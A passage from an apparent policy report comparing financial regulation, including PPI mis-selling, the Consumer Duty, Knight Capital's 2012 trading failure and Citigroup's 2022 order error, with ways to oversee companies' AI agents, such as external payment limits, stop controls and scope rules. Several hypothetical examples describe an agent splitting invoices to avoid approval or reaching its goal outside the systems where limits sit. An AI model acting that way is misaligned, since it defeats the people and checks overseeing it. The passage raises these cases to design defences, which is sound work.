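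When the court ruled in April 2011, Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the estimated cost of the measures at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. Firms paid £28.6 million that month and £535.5 million in December, according to the FCA, the FSA's successor. By the end of 2019 they had paid £38.3 billion since January 2011, about twelve times the higher estimate. The comparison is rough, because the total covers all PPI compensation, including goodwill payments and cases based on specific rules. Part of the rise in 2011 came from complaints that had built up during the court case.

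### Judgement by hindsight

The banks' trade body, the BBA, complained that the FSA's requirements "effectively apply new standards to past sales", as City AM's *Banks fight refunds in £3.2bn payment protection ruling* reported. A bank trains its staff and designs its sales scripts around explicit rules. If the regulator later decides that a principle required more, the bank can't change how it made several years of sales.

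The FSA answered that the Principles had applied to PPI since 2005 and that it had always said they went further than its detailed rules. In 2004, for example, it had told senior managers to add to those rules by thinking for themselves about fairness. Its lawyer argued that no firm could have believed it was entitled to give an unfair sales talk. The FSA also said in November 2010 that a common failing did not automatically make a sale unlawful, and that firms still had to look at the circumstances.

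Ouseley largely agreed and saw the measures as a change of emphasis. But the BBA had based its case on the meaning of the legislation and not argued that the FSA had led firms to expect something else, so the ruling doesn't settle whether banks had fair warning of every requirement.

Their complaint is strongest over refunds. In 2006 the ombudsman service rejected a customer's complaint about a poor refund because both the loan agreement and the policy summary had disclosed it. That year the industry agreed with the FSA to illustrate the effect of such refunds in the summary. In a later case the seller's summary mentioned the refund, but the ombudsman still upheld the customer's complaint because the customer had not received clear enough information. The ombudsman service denied that it had changed its approach, but a bank could reasonably have concluded from the earlier decision that written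 disclosure was enough. Their complaint is much weaker where a bank sold insurance to someone it knew could never claim, because that was obviously unfair even without a new list of failings.

A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing its interpretation as soon as it has one, and by distinguishing plainly wrong conduct from conduct that reasonable firms disagreed about. Neither step would have weakened PPI customers' protection against the worst sales.

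### When fear of liability creates an unintended rule

Schwarcz (2009) warns in *The ‘Principles’ Paradox* that people who can't predict when they will be liable tend to follow the most conservative reading of a principle, especially if they have enough money to be worth suing. In effect, they follow a detailed rule that no regulator chose. Suppose a supervisor heavily fined a company after its AI agent made a single mistaken payment. Other companies might decide that effective control meant having a person approve every payment, however small, and lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

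Schwarcz's remedy is to protect people who use their judgement in good faith. Black adds that a regulator can reduce the risk of a wrong guess by issuing guidance, or limit the consequences by treating honest mistakes leniently.

Contrary to what Schwarcz's argument might suggest, many banks kept mis-selling PPI even though they had plenty of money and were subject to open-ended Principles. They probably did not expect to pay for it. PPI was profitable, fines were low, and customers couldn't sue over the Principles. The paradox therefore depends on how likely and how large a firm expects its liability to be. Some fear of being second-guessed is useful, since it helped make accountants more careful in the experiment by Agoglia and colleagues. A regulator has to create enough of this fear to discourage the worst conduct without making firms refuse reasonable business.

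### The Consumer Duty

Ten years after taking over from the FSA, the FCA introduced the Consumer Duty, a new set of requirements for firms that serve the public, which is now part of the existing law that applies when those firms use AI agents. The Duty applied from 31 July 2023 to products still on sale and a year later to older ones. Where it applies, a new principle replaces Principles 6 and 7. The FCA's *A new Consumer Duty* (2022) sets out its structure:

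| Layer | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Consumer Principle | Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers |
| Three general rules | Act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives |
| Rules on four outcomes | Suitable products and services, fair value, information that customers can understand, and adequate support |

The FCA also issued 121 pages of guidance and a 161-page policy statement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View* (2022). Some firms and consumer groups worried about adding all this to the existing Handbook. The FCA found no conflicts that needed immediate changes, so the new principle initially added to the rulebook more than it simplified it.

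The Duty's design responds to both complaints about principles. The FCA said it would judge past conduct by the standards of the time. It also decided not to let customers sue over the Duty for now, partly because firms might otherwise stop serving people they considered risky. Some consumer organisations were disappointed, and firms still warned that uncertainty about outcomes could make them too cautious.

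The biggest practical change is that a firm must monitor, and be able to show, whether its customers are getting good outcomes. Each year its board or other governing body must receive a report on the results, any poor outcomes and what the firm will do about them, as Oxera's *Consumer Duty board reports* explains. The FCA hopes to find harmful practices before they spread, which the FSA failed to do with PPI.

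Reviews published in 2026 suggest that firms are still learning to produce useful evidence. In April the FCA found stronger board oversight and wider use of data in the second year's reports but wanted more progress, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026). TLT's *FCA product governance review* reports that in July the FCA published a review of how firms design and monitor products, based on a survey of 38 firms the previous October. Some firms relied too much on complaints to detect harm. Others had changed a product but could not show whether the change had helped customers, according to CMS's *FCA Review*.

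Another FCA review that month looked at how firms monitor outcomes. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026) reports that some firms had never clearly defined a good or a poor outcome. Such a firm can collect a lot of data without learning whether it is meeting the Duty.

These reviews examined firms' methods, so they can't establish whether the Duty has made customers better off. The FCA planned to measure that through surveys, complaints data and the ombudsman's decisions. When it made the rules, it could not put a monetary value on the benefits, and only one firm gave it an estimate of the costs. Firms may also concentrate on paperwork, and better records are useful to a supervisor only if somebody compares them with what happens to customers. The law firm Linklaters, in *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration*, noted that many of the FCA's criticisms of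 retail banks concerned their evidence and not their conduct.

### What a principle needs from its supervisor

PPI complicates Black's favourable account of retail supervision. The FSA's programme for treating customers fairly covered the market in which banks sold the policies, and Principle 6 applied to both. The programme may have prevented other harm, but neither it nor the detailed rules for selling insurance stopped the period's largest mis-selling scandal in time.

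By July 2008 the FSA already had evidence of widespread mis-selling from its own work and that of the Competition Commission, as the ombudsman service reminded it in its letter. The FSA then took two years and two consultations to publish its measures, and the court case took another eight months. The Principles gave customers a strong claim to compensation afterwards, but they could have prevented more of the loss only if the FSA had intervened earlier.

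Early intervention needs staff who can recognise a problem without waiting for a rule to be broken. The FSA had trouble directing its staff to do this. Black points out that it chose which firms to examine using a separate system of risk scores, and generally applied the Principles only once it was considering punishment. A supervisor would make better use of the same principle by asking from the start which products might be unfair, or which agents might be outside their company's control.

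Supervisors also need different methods for different firms. Black draws on Robert Baldwin's argument that discussion works best with firms that understand their duties and want to meet them. With firms that neither know nor care what they should do, a supervisor does better with a clear rule to point to. The FSA's experience supports keeping some detailed rules for this reason, but PPI also shows why firms shouldn't be able to treat those rules as their only duties.

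Black concludes that principles depend on trust between regulators and firms, and that the crisis had destroyed that trust. The FSA's use of mystery shoppers suggests that checking can replace some of it. The supervisor of a company's payment agent could similarly send the agent test invoices, including duplicates and requests to pay a changed bank account. The supervisor's staff would need to understand the results and have the power to suspend the agent's payments while the company fixed any problem. Fines could also be linked to the value of the payments, as the FSA's 2010 framework linked them to revenue. This would make it harder for a company to treat penalties as a minor cost of using the agent.

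## Automated trading: requirements for software that acts without approval

A trading algorithm is the closest precedent in finance for an AI agent because it chooses whether, when or at what price to trade and sends the orders itself, sometimes more than a thousand a second. A supervisor can suspend a company's payment agent only after something has visibly gone wrong. In automated trading that can be too late, because a firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its staff understand what is happening. Regulators have therefore required limits that apply automatically.

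### The Market Access Rule

Investors reach American stock exchanges through brokers, and a broker is legally responsible for every order sent under its identifier. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without passing through the broker's systems, an arrangement known as "naked" access. These brokers could neither see nor stop trades for which they were liable. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates what might happen if an algorithm malfunctioned and repeatedly sent orders for 300 shares at $20:

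1,000 orders a second × 120 seconds × $6,000 = $720 million

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, ended naked access by requiring brokers to have automated controls that check each order before it reaches the exchange. The controls must reject any order that would take the customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also be reasonably designed to catch duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size. The broker must count the orders it has sent toward these limits, not just completed trades, because exposure builds up too quickly to wait for orders to be filled.

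The rule specifies when the controls must operate but contains no dollar limits. Each broker sets its own limits after examining each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and the SEC expects the broker to document its decision. One firm commenting on the proposal feared that a broker could break the rule merely by not setting finer limits for particular shares or sectors "where appropriate". The SEC kept the wording because it thought a single model would not suit every broker.

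The SEC was stricter about how limits add up. Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million and trades on five exchanges. If the broker applies the limit separately at each exchange, it can allow only $200,000 at each, and it can't move an unused amount from one to another. Otherwise the customer could trade up to $5 million. But the SEC let brokers use their own risk models to discount orders that were unlikely to result in trades. Those models could be too optimistic, as German banks' default estimates were, although brokers have to keep checking the models' accuracy.

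The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive" control, with a limited exception for customers that are registered brokers. A broker may buy the software from an outside supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

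Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, just over a year after the rule's first compliance date, it made a software error that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required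 a check.

On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

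Knight had received warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the router. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

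Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC found breaches in several parts of the rule:

| Part of the rule | What it requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
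| (c)(1)(i) | Block orders that exceed pre-set capital limits | No firm-wide limit that could stop orders |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Block erroneous and duplicate orders | No adequate check on orders leaving the router |
| (b) | Maintain and describe a reasonably designed system of controls | Poor safeguards for installing code, no guidance for emergencies, an incomplete description |
| (e)(1) | Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that overlooked a possible router malfunction |
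| (e)(2) | Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Letting brokers set their own limits did not cause this loss. The account had a $2 million limit, and Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. A limit set by the SEC would have failed in the same way if Knight had not connected it to the router. The weakness was in how Knight assessed its own compliance. Its staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

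The SEC used both the specific and the open-ended parts of the rule. The duties to block excessive and erroneous orders made the main breaches fairly easy to establish. Those duties do not cover how a broker installs software, so the SEC relied on the general duty in part (b) for the missed server. A broker could object, as the banks did over PPI, that nobody had told it to have a second technician check the work. That argument would not have helped Knight much, because it also lacked the specific controls.

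Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). That was less than 3% of what it had already lost from the error. Trading firms have a strong reason to install limits because they bear much of the loss themselves. When an AI agent's mistakes mainly harm customers or suppliers, its deployer has less reason to install them, so penalties have to provide more of the incentive.

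### The European requirements

The European Union regulates algorithmic trading in more detail. MiFID II, its main law on investment markets, and a technical standard known as RTS 6 have both applied since 2018. RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), covers an algorithm from development to daily use. Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU.

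Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it away from live trading and set limits on what it may trade, including the price, value and number of its orders. A person designated by senior management must authorise its use and any substantial update. The firm must also record who made and who approved each material software change.

While the algorithm is trading, automatic controls must block orders that are unusually large or priced outside a set range, and must cap the number of messages the firm sends. Another control disables the system after a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated employee switches it back on. Such a control, with a sensible threshold, might have stopped Power Peg within seconds.

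The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the algorithm in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds of an event. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange immediately, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". Each year it must assess its own systems and compliance and have senior management approve the resulting report.

RTS 6 leaves the order limits to the firm, as the Market Access Rule does, but it sets the volume for the annual stress test. The firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Regulators don't have to revise this rule as trading grows, although the test will be too easy if a firm's activity more than doubles before the next test.

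The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were in how firms assessed and managed those controls. Some self-assessments left out whole subjects, such as outsourced technology, and some firms had not made clear who was responsible for the controls. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the seller's simulations. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two firms to provide attestations, or formal assurances of improvement.

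### A trader overrides hundreds of warnings

Citigroup's London trading business had automatic limits and also asked a person to confirm large orders. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed that value into the field for the number of units. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the resulting order:

| Stage | Value |
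|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Amount stopped by limits the trader couldn't override | $248 billion |
| Amount the trader then confirmed | $196 billion |
| Amount blocked at the next system | $7 billion |
| Amount suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The order produced 711 warnings in a single window, which showed only the first 18 lines. At five seconds each, reading all 711 would have taken about an hour. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were "hard blocks", which a trader could not override. The other 646 were "soft blocks", which the trader could dismiss without scrolling down, and did. A second window then displayed the total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

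The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares within five minutes, and the error cost Citigroup $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined the business £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. It was the PRA's first case under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. Both regulators relied on broad duties, such as acting with due skill and care, and on their requirements for trading systems.

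Automatic controls stopped most of the order, and human approval stopped none of it. The software was also set to spread the sales over the day, so the trader had time to notice the mistake and cancel the remaining orders about 14 minutes after entering them. The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had since 2013.

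The monitoring staff also failed to respond in time. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

Human approval can still be useful, including where AI law requires human oversight. The person who approved the order had also made the mistake, and the first window buried the important fact under hundreds of lines. A colleague who saw only the basket's total and the desk's normal order size would have had a much better chance of stopping the order. A company that asks an employee to approve an agent's payments should therefore keep the requests few, put the unusual facts first and choose someone who didn't set up the task.

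The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, an exchange rejected a large purchase because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order. Staff divided it into two smaller orders and sent the first, without noticing that the exchange had also rejected a matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back.

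### European guidance in 2026

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) after a review of firms' controls prompted by the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA expects firms to have hard blocks that traders cannot override or avoid by splitting an order into smaller pieces. When software splits an order for ordinary reasons, the firm should check the original order, each piece and the running total. The same checks would catch a payment agent that split an invoice to avoid approval.

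ESMA also closed a possible gap in scope. In its view, trading is algorithmic if software determined any feature of the order, such as its price, timing or size, even if a trader authorises each order. Under the same approach, an AI agent would still fall within the rules if an employee had to click "approve" on everything it does, though the click may be a useful control.

The briefing treats retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may call for new tests, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing isn't binding, and ESMA (2026) said on publication that it might update the document as technology develops. Such guidance is easier to revise than RTS 6, but it is also easier for a firm that disagrees with it to resist.

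### Regulation AT and its three replacements

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed detailed requirements for automated trading in 2015 and withdrew them in 2020. The proposal, known as Regulation AT, would have required some firms that trade by algorithm to register with the CFTC and would have prescribed controls for traders, brokers and exchanges. Dan Berkovitz, a former CFTC commissioner, recalled at a forum reported by the compliance software company Norm Ai (2026) that the original proposal would have imposed controls even on programmers. The proposal's most disputed provision would have let the CFTC inspect firms' source code without a subpoena.

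The CFTC replaced the proposal with three short principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must put all electronic orders through risk controls before they can trade. It must tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

Supporters of the principles could point out that an exchange sees every order in its market and can update its controls as trading changes. Trading firms also feared that their source code, often their most valuable secret, would leak from a government agency. Critics replied that exchanges earn fees from the trading they are supposed to restrain, and that the principles largely let them decide what is reasonable. The CFTC also gave up the direct oversight that registration would have given it over firms that write their own algorithms.

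Knight's failure gives each side some support. An exchange might have noticed the flood of orders, but it could not have seen the old function or the missed server, so duties on exchanges alone would not have addressed the cause. Yet an inspector reading the new source code might have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in the installation. American regulators chose a middle course for share trading. Brokers are responsible for the controls, and the *Market Access Rule* page of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, refers to a requirement to register people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms.

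### Circuit breakers

Limits on individual firms don't help much when many firms sell at once. A circuit breaker pauses trading in one share, or in the whole market, when prices move too far. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

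A short pause in trading can be enough to stop a fall. On 6 May 2010 American markets fell by more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered. The main stock index future began to recover after its exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. But a circuit breaker acts only after prices have moved, and it stops everyone from trading, including investors who have done nothing wrong. It can also miss a serious error. The 4% fall during Citigroup's sales would not have triggered the American market-wide circuit breaker.

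In Europe, exchanges operate their own circuit breakers under a separate standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). RTS 6 also requires a trading firm's systems to alert its staff when one of its algorithms triggers a pause. The FCA has proposed moving parts of Britain's version of the exchange standard into its own handbook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

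AI agents could need something similar if many companies used the same model and it made the same mistake for all of them at once. Each company's payments might stay within its own limit while the total rose sharply. A payment network could then pause payments started by agents, but it couldn't stop them from deleting files or sending emails, because those actions don't pass through a common exchange.

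### What carries over to AI agents

Limits should be enforced outside the software they restrain. A company can tell its payment agent not to spend more than £250,000 a day, but the agent may misread the instruction or lose track of the total. If the bank enforces the same limit, an agent sending payments of £5,000 has to stop after 50 in a day, even if it has misread its instructions. The limit should cover all the company's accounts together and count payments when the agent orders them. Only designated employees should be able to change it.

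The company also needs to be able to stop the agent before anyone has found the fault. Knight's engineers made matters worse by trying to repair a system that was still trading. Staff should know who may stop the agent and when, and should practise doing it. Stopping has its own risks, which is why RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A company that stops its agent would need another way to make urgent payments and a plan for half-finished tasks. Even a well-tested stop can't reverse what the agent has already done, such as paying a supplier.

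A named person should authorise the agent and each substantial change to it. This is harder for an AI agent than for a trading algorithm that a firm writes itself, because the developer of the underlying model may update it without involving the deployer. Under RTS 6, a trading firm remains fully responsible for software it buys, and ESMA expects the firm's contracts to give it enough access and control to meet that responsibility. The deployer of an agent could ask for advance notice of updates and time to test them. A signature adds little if the person signing hasn't learned what the controls can and can't do, as Knight's certificate shows.

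The comparison is weakest in what the limits measure. An order to buy shares has a quantity and a price, and a computer can check that price against a recent market price. The computer can reject an order for $444 billion without knowing why anyone placed it. Many of an agent's actions have no comparable measure. An email accepting a supplier's new contract terms and an email confirming a delivery date each count as one message, so a cap on messages can't distinguish between them.

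Testing is harder for the same reason. A trading firm can replay a day of market stress and see which orders its algorithm sends. A company can replay old invoices, but it can't list in advance every request a supplier might make or every way an agent might combine its tools. An agent with access to email and company records may also reach its goal without using the payment system where the company placed its limits.

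For example, a payment limit would not stop an agent from changing a supplier's bank details, because the change itself moves no money. Yet the change could send every later payment to a thief. The company could deny the agent permission to make such changes, or require an employee to confirm the new details with the supplier by telephone before they take effect.

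## Which firms and agents are covered when the product is new

A requirement can fail because of its scope, even if the duty it imposes would work. A lawmaker could require every company to keep effective control of its AI agents, but the duty would not apply to a system that the law doesn't count as an agent. The problem is worst for new products, because the people who set the scope did not have them in mind.

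### American bank guidance that leaves out agents

American banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan, value securities and detect fraud. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk that such models are wrong or that banks misuse them. The regulators expected banks to keep a list of their models, test them, and have independent experts challenge them.

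On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the idea of independent challenge but excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text and other content. A footnote gives the only reason, that both are "novel and rapidly evolving", but does not define either term.

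SR 26-2 also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank's old program for paying invoices is therefore too simple to be covered. An AI agent that does the same job is also excluded, because it is too new. The guidance does cover a statistical model that estimates whether an invoice is fraudulent, even though the model can't make payments.

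There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The guidance defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, which a bank can compare with what later happened. An agent produces actions, and its developer may update it after the bank has finished testing. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had slowed careful use of them. But it distinguishes removing a framework that doesn't fit from removing one without replacing it.

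Rapid change is also a weak reason for leaving agents out of SR 26-2, because the document consists mostly of principles, which should outlast changes in products. Independent challenge and clear responsibility are as useful for an agent as for a credit model. The agencies could have applied those principles to agents and exempted agents only from the parts that assume a numerical estimate.

The exclusion changed banks' legal position less than it might seem to. SR 26-2 isn't binding even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A bank that runs a payment agent still has three kinds of duty or expectation to meet:

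- It must obey the laws that apply to the activity, such as those on lending, privacy and money laundering.
- It must avoid unsafe or unsound practices, which supervisors can act against whatever technology the bank uses.
- Under the footnote that excludes agents, its own risk management and governance should determine what controls they need.

These requirements are open-ended, and for several months banks had little official help in applying them to agents. In August, the OCC and FDIC also narrowed their supervision, telling examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Under that instruction, examiners might give little attention to an agent that often makes small mistakes at customers' expense, even if the bank has no good way of controlling it.

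The agencies promised to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the request would come "in the near future". *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described it as planned in July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The agencies and two other regulators had asked a similar question about AI in March 2021, according to the NCUA (2021), which supervises credit unions.

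Supervisors meanwhile began to fill the gap without changing the guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited unnamed people who said federal regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

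On 4 November, six and a half months after the exclusion, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The framework lists sixteen areas to consider, from an agent's permitted uses to internal audit. It creates no new expectations for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks do not have to assess themselves against it. Banks can use the framework to see what examiners may ask about their agents, but it does not specify which answers examiners will accept.

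### Buy-now-pay-later credit

British buy-now-pay-later lenders stayed outside most consumer credit regulation for years because their product fitted an old exemption. A shopper who buys a £120 jacket might pay the lender £40 a month for three months, with no interest. The law exempted interest-free credit repaid within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments. The exemption spared ordinary businesses, such as a gym that let members spread an annual fee, the cost of becoming regulated lenders.

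Online lenders built a large business on it. In February 2021 the Woolard Review, which the FCA had commissioned, called for urgent regulation. It reported that use of these loans had nearly quadrupled in 2020, to £2.7 billion. At one major bank, more than a tenth of the customers who used them were already in arrears.

The government agreed that month to regulate the loans, but it then held several consultations and let a draft law stall. Parliament approved the change in 2025, and the new regime began on 15 July 2026, more than five years after the review. The market had grown to more than £13 billion a year by 2024, about five times its size when the review called for urgent action.

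The FCA's broad principles were of little use in the meantime, because neither Principle 6 nor the later Consumer Duty applied to exempt loans, so it had to rely on laws with a different scope. In 2022 it used general consumer law on unfair contract terms to persuade Clearpay, Klarna, Laybuy and Openpay to change their contracts. Three of the four also agreed to refund some late fees. The FCA persuaded PayPal and QVC to make similar changes in 2023. It also warned lenders about misleading advertisements.

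These measures helped some customers, but the FCA could not use them to make lenders check whether borrowers could afford their loans. Similarly, an agent that falls outside a special AI law would still be subject to contract, consumer and data protection law. Those laws may let a regulator deal with the worst conduct, but they probably won't require the company to test the agent or keep records of what it does.

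The new boundary also covers only loans from a separate lender, so a shop that offers the same interest-free instalments itself remains exempt. A lender could have used this exemption by buying the jacket from the shop and reselling it to the customer, so the law specifically covers that arrangement. Large retailers can still lend directly under the exemption, though their customers run much the same risk of falling behind on payments.

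### Technology as the boundary

Naming the technology is the simplest way to cover a new product, but the definitions used by the DRCF and the AI Agent Index already differ on whether an old invoice-paying program is an agent. The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't cover the program, because the Act isn't meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written by people.

A definition that depends on autonomy is also easy to avoid. If a law covers only systems that complete most tasks independently, a company can add a button that an employee must press every few steps. The agent then falls outside the law even if the employee presses the button without looking. ESMA's briefing closed the same loophole for trading software by covering it even when a trader authorises its orders.

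Even the name of a technology can change. The OCC's framework covers "Super Intelligence", a term the agency adopted after an executive order in the autumn of 2026. The term includes everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, as well as the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of those technologies. An examiner can work with this wording because the framework imposes no duties. It would be a poor definition for a law with penalties, since nobody can establish whether a particular program has "promise".

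Defining a rule's scope by technology works best where the technology itself causes the problem. For example, a rule that people must be told when they are talking to a machine has to define what counts as a machine. But paying the wrong supplier does the same damage whether or not the software that made the payment uses a language model.

### Training compute and company size

Some laws on the most capable AI models use training compute, the number of calculations a computer performs to create a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so places extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common approximation for a language model is:

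Operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable values inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

This threshold resembles the 90% lease test but is less decisive, because a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. FASB softened its 3% test for special purpose entities in a similar way. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

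California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Counting affiliates stops a developer from splitting into smaller companies to stay below the revenue threshold. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

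A large advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check the estimate against the hardware used. Its weakness is that it measures an input rather than a model's abilities. As chips become cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer unusually capable. Better training methods also let developers produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold.

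Developers can also shift compute out of a model's training, either by training a small model on a large model's output or by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. The AI Act's preamble addresses part of this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but compute used after the model's release does not count.

Size thresholds have a different weakness. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a bank with $29 billion may have less reason to read it than a bank above the threshold that uses the same software for the same purpose. The agencies made the threshold less strict by saying that the guidance may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models. A strict threshold would have been easier to apply, but it would have given a growing bank a reason to stay just below it.

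California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 partly because it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A company's size is still a sensible way to decide whether it can afford an expensive duty. But size is a poor guide to whether a company should have to control its agents at all, because a company with ten employees can give an agent access to its whole bank account.

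### Activities and permissions

Financial regulators usually define scope by activity, such as lending, taking deposits or arranging investments. A definition based on activity stays useful longer than a list of technologies, since people will still borrow money after they stop using today's AI models. The main danger is that a business can grow inside an exemption written for something else, as buy-now-pay-later credit did.

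The AI Act similarly defines "high-risk" systems by listing sensitive uses, including decisions about jobs and personal credit. Paying a company's suppliers isn't on the list. Even a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A developer therefore benefits from describing a tool as preparing a decision, even if the employee who makes the decision nearly always follows the tool's recommendation.

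Coverage also depends on dates. According to Paech, EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the strictest high-risk duties, in some cases until 2028, and systems in use before the new deadlines receive special treatment. He warns that a longer delay lets more systems become established before the duties apply. It also gives companies a reason to release systems early.

The most useful alternative for agents is to look at what a company lets an agent do. The OCC's framework ranks uses by their possible consequences, how much authority the bank delegates, and how closely people oversee the system. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further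 factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how many systems the agent can reach.

The table applies several boundaries to three systems. Two are run by a company that pays its own suppliers, and the third only writes drafts. The row for SR 26-2 assumes a bank runs the system.

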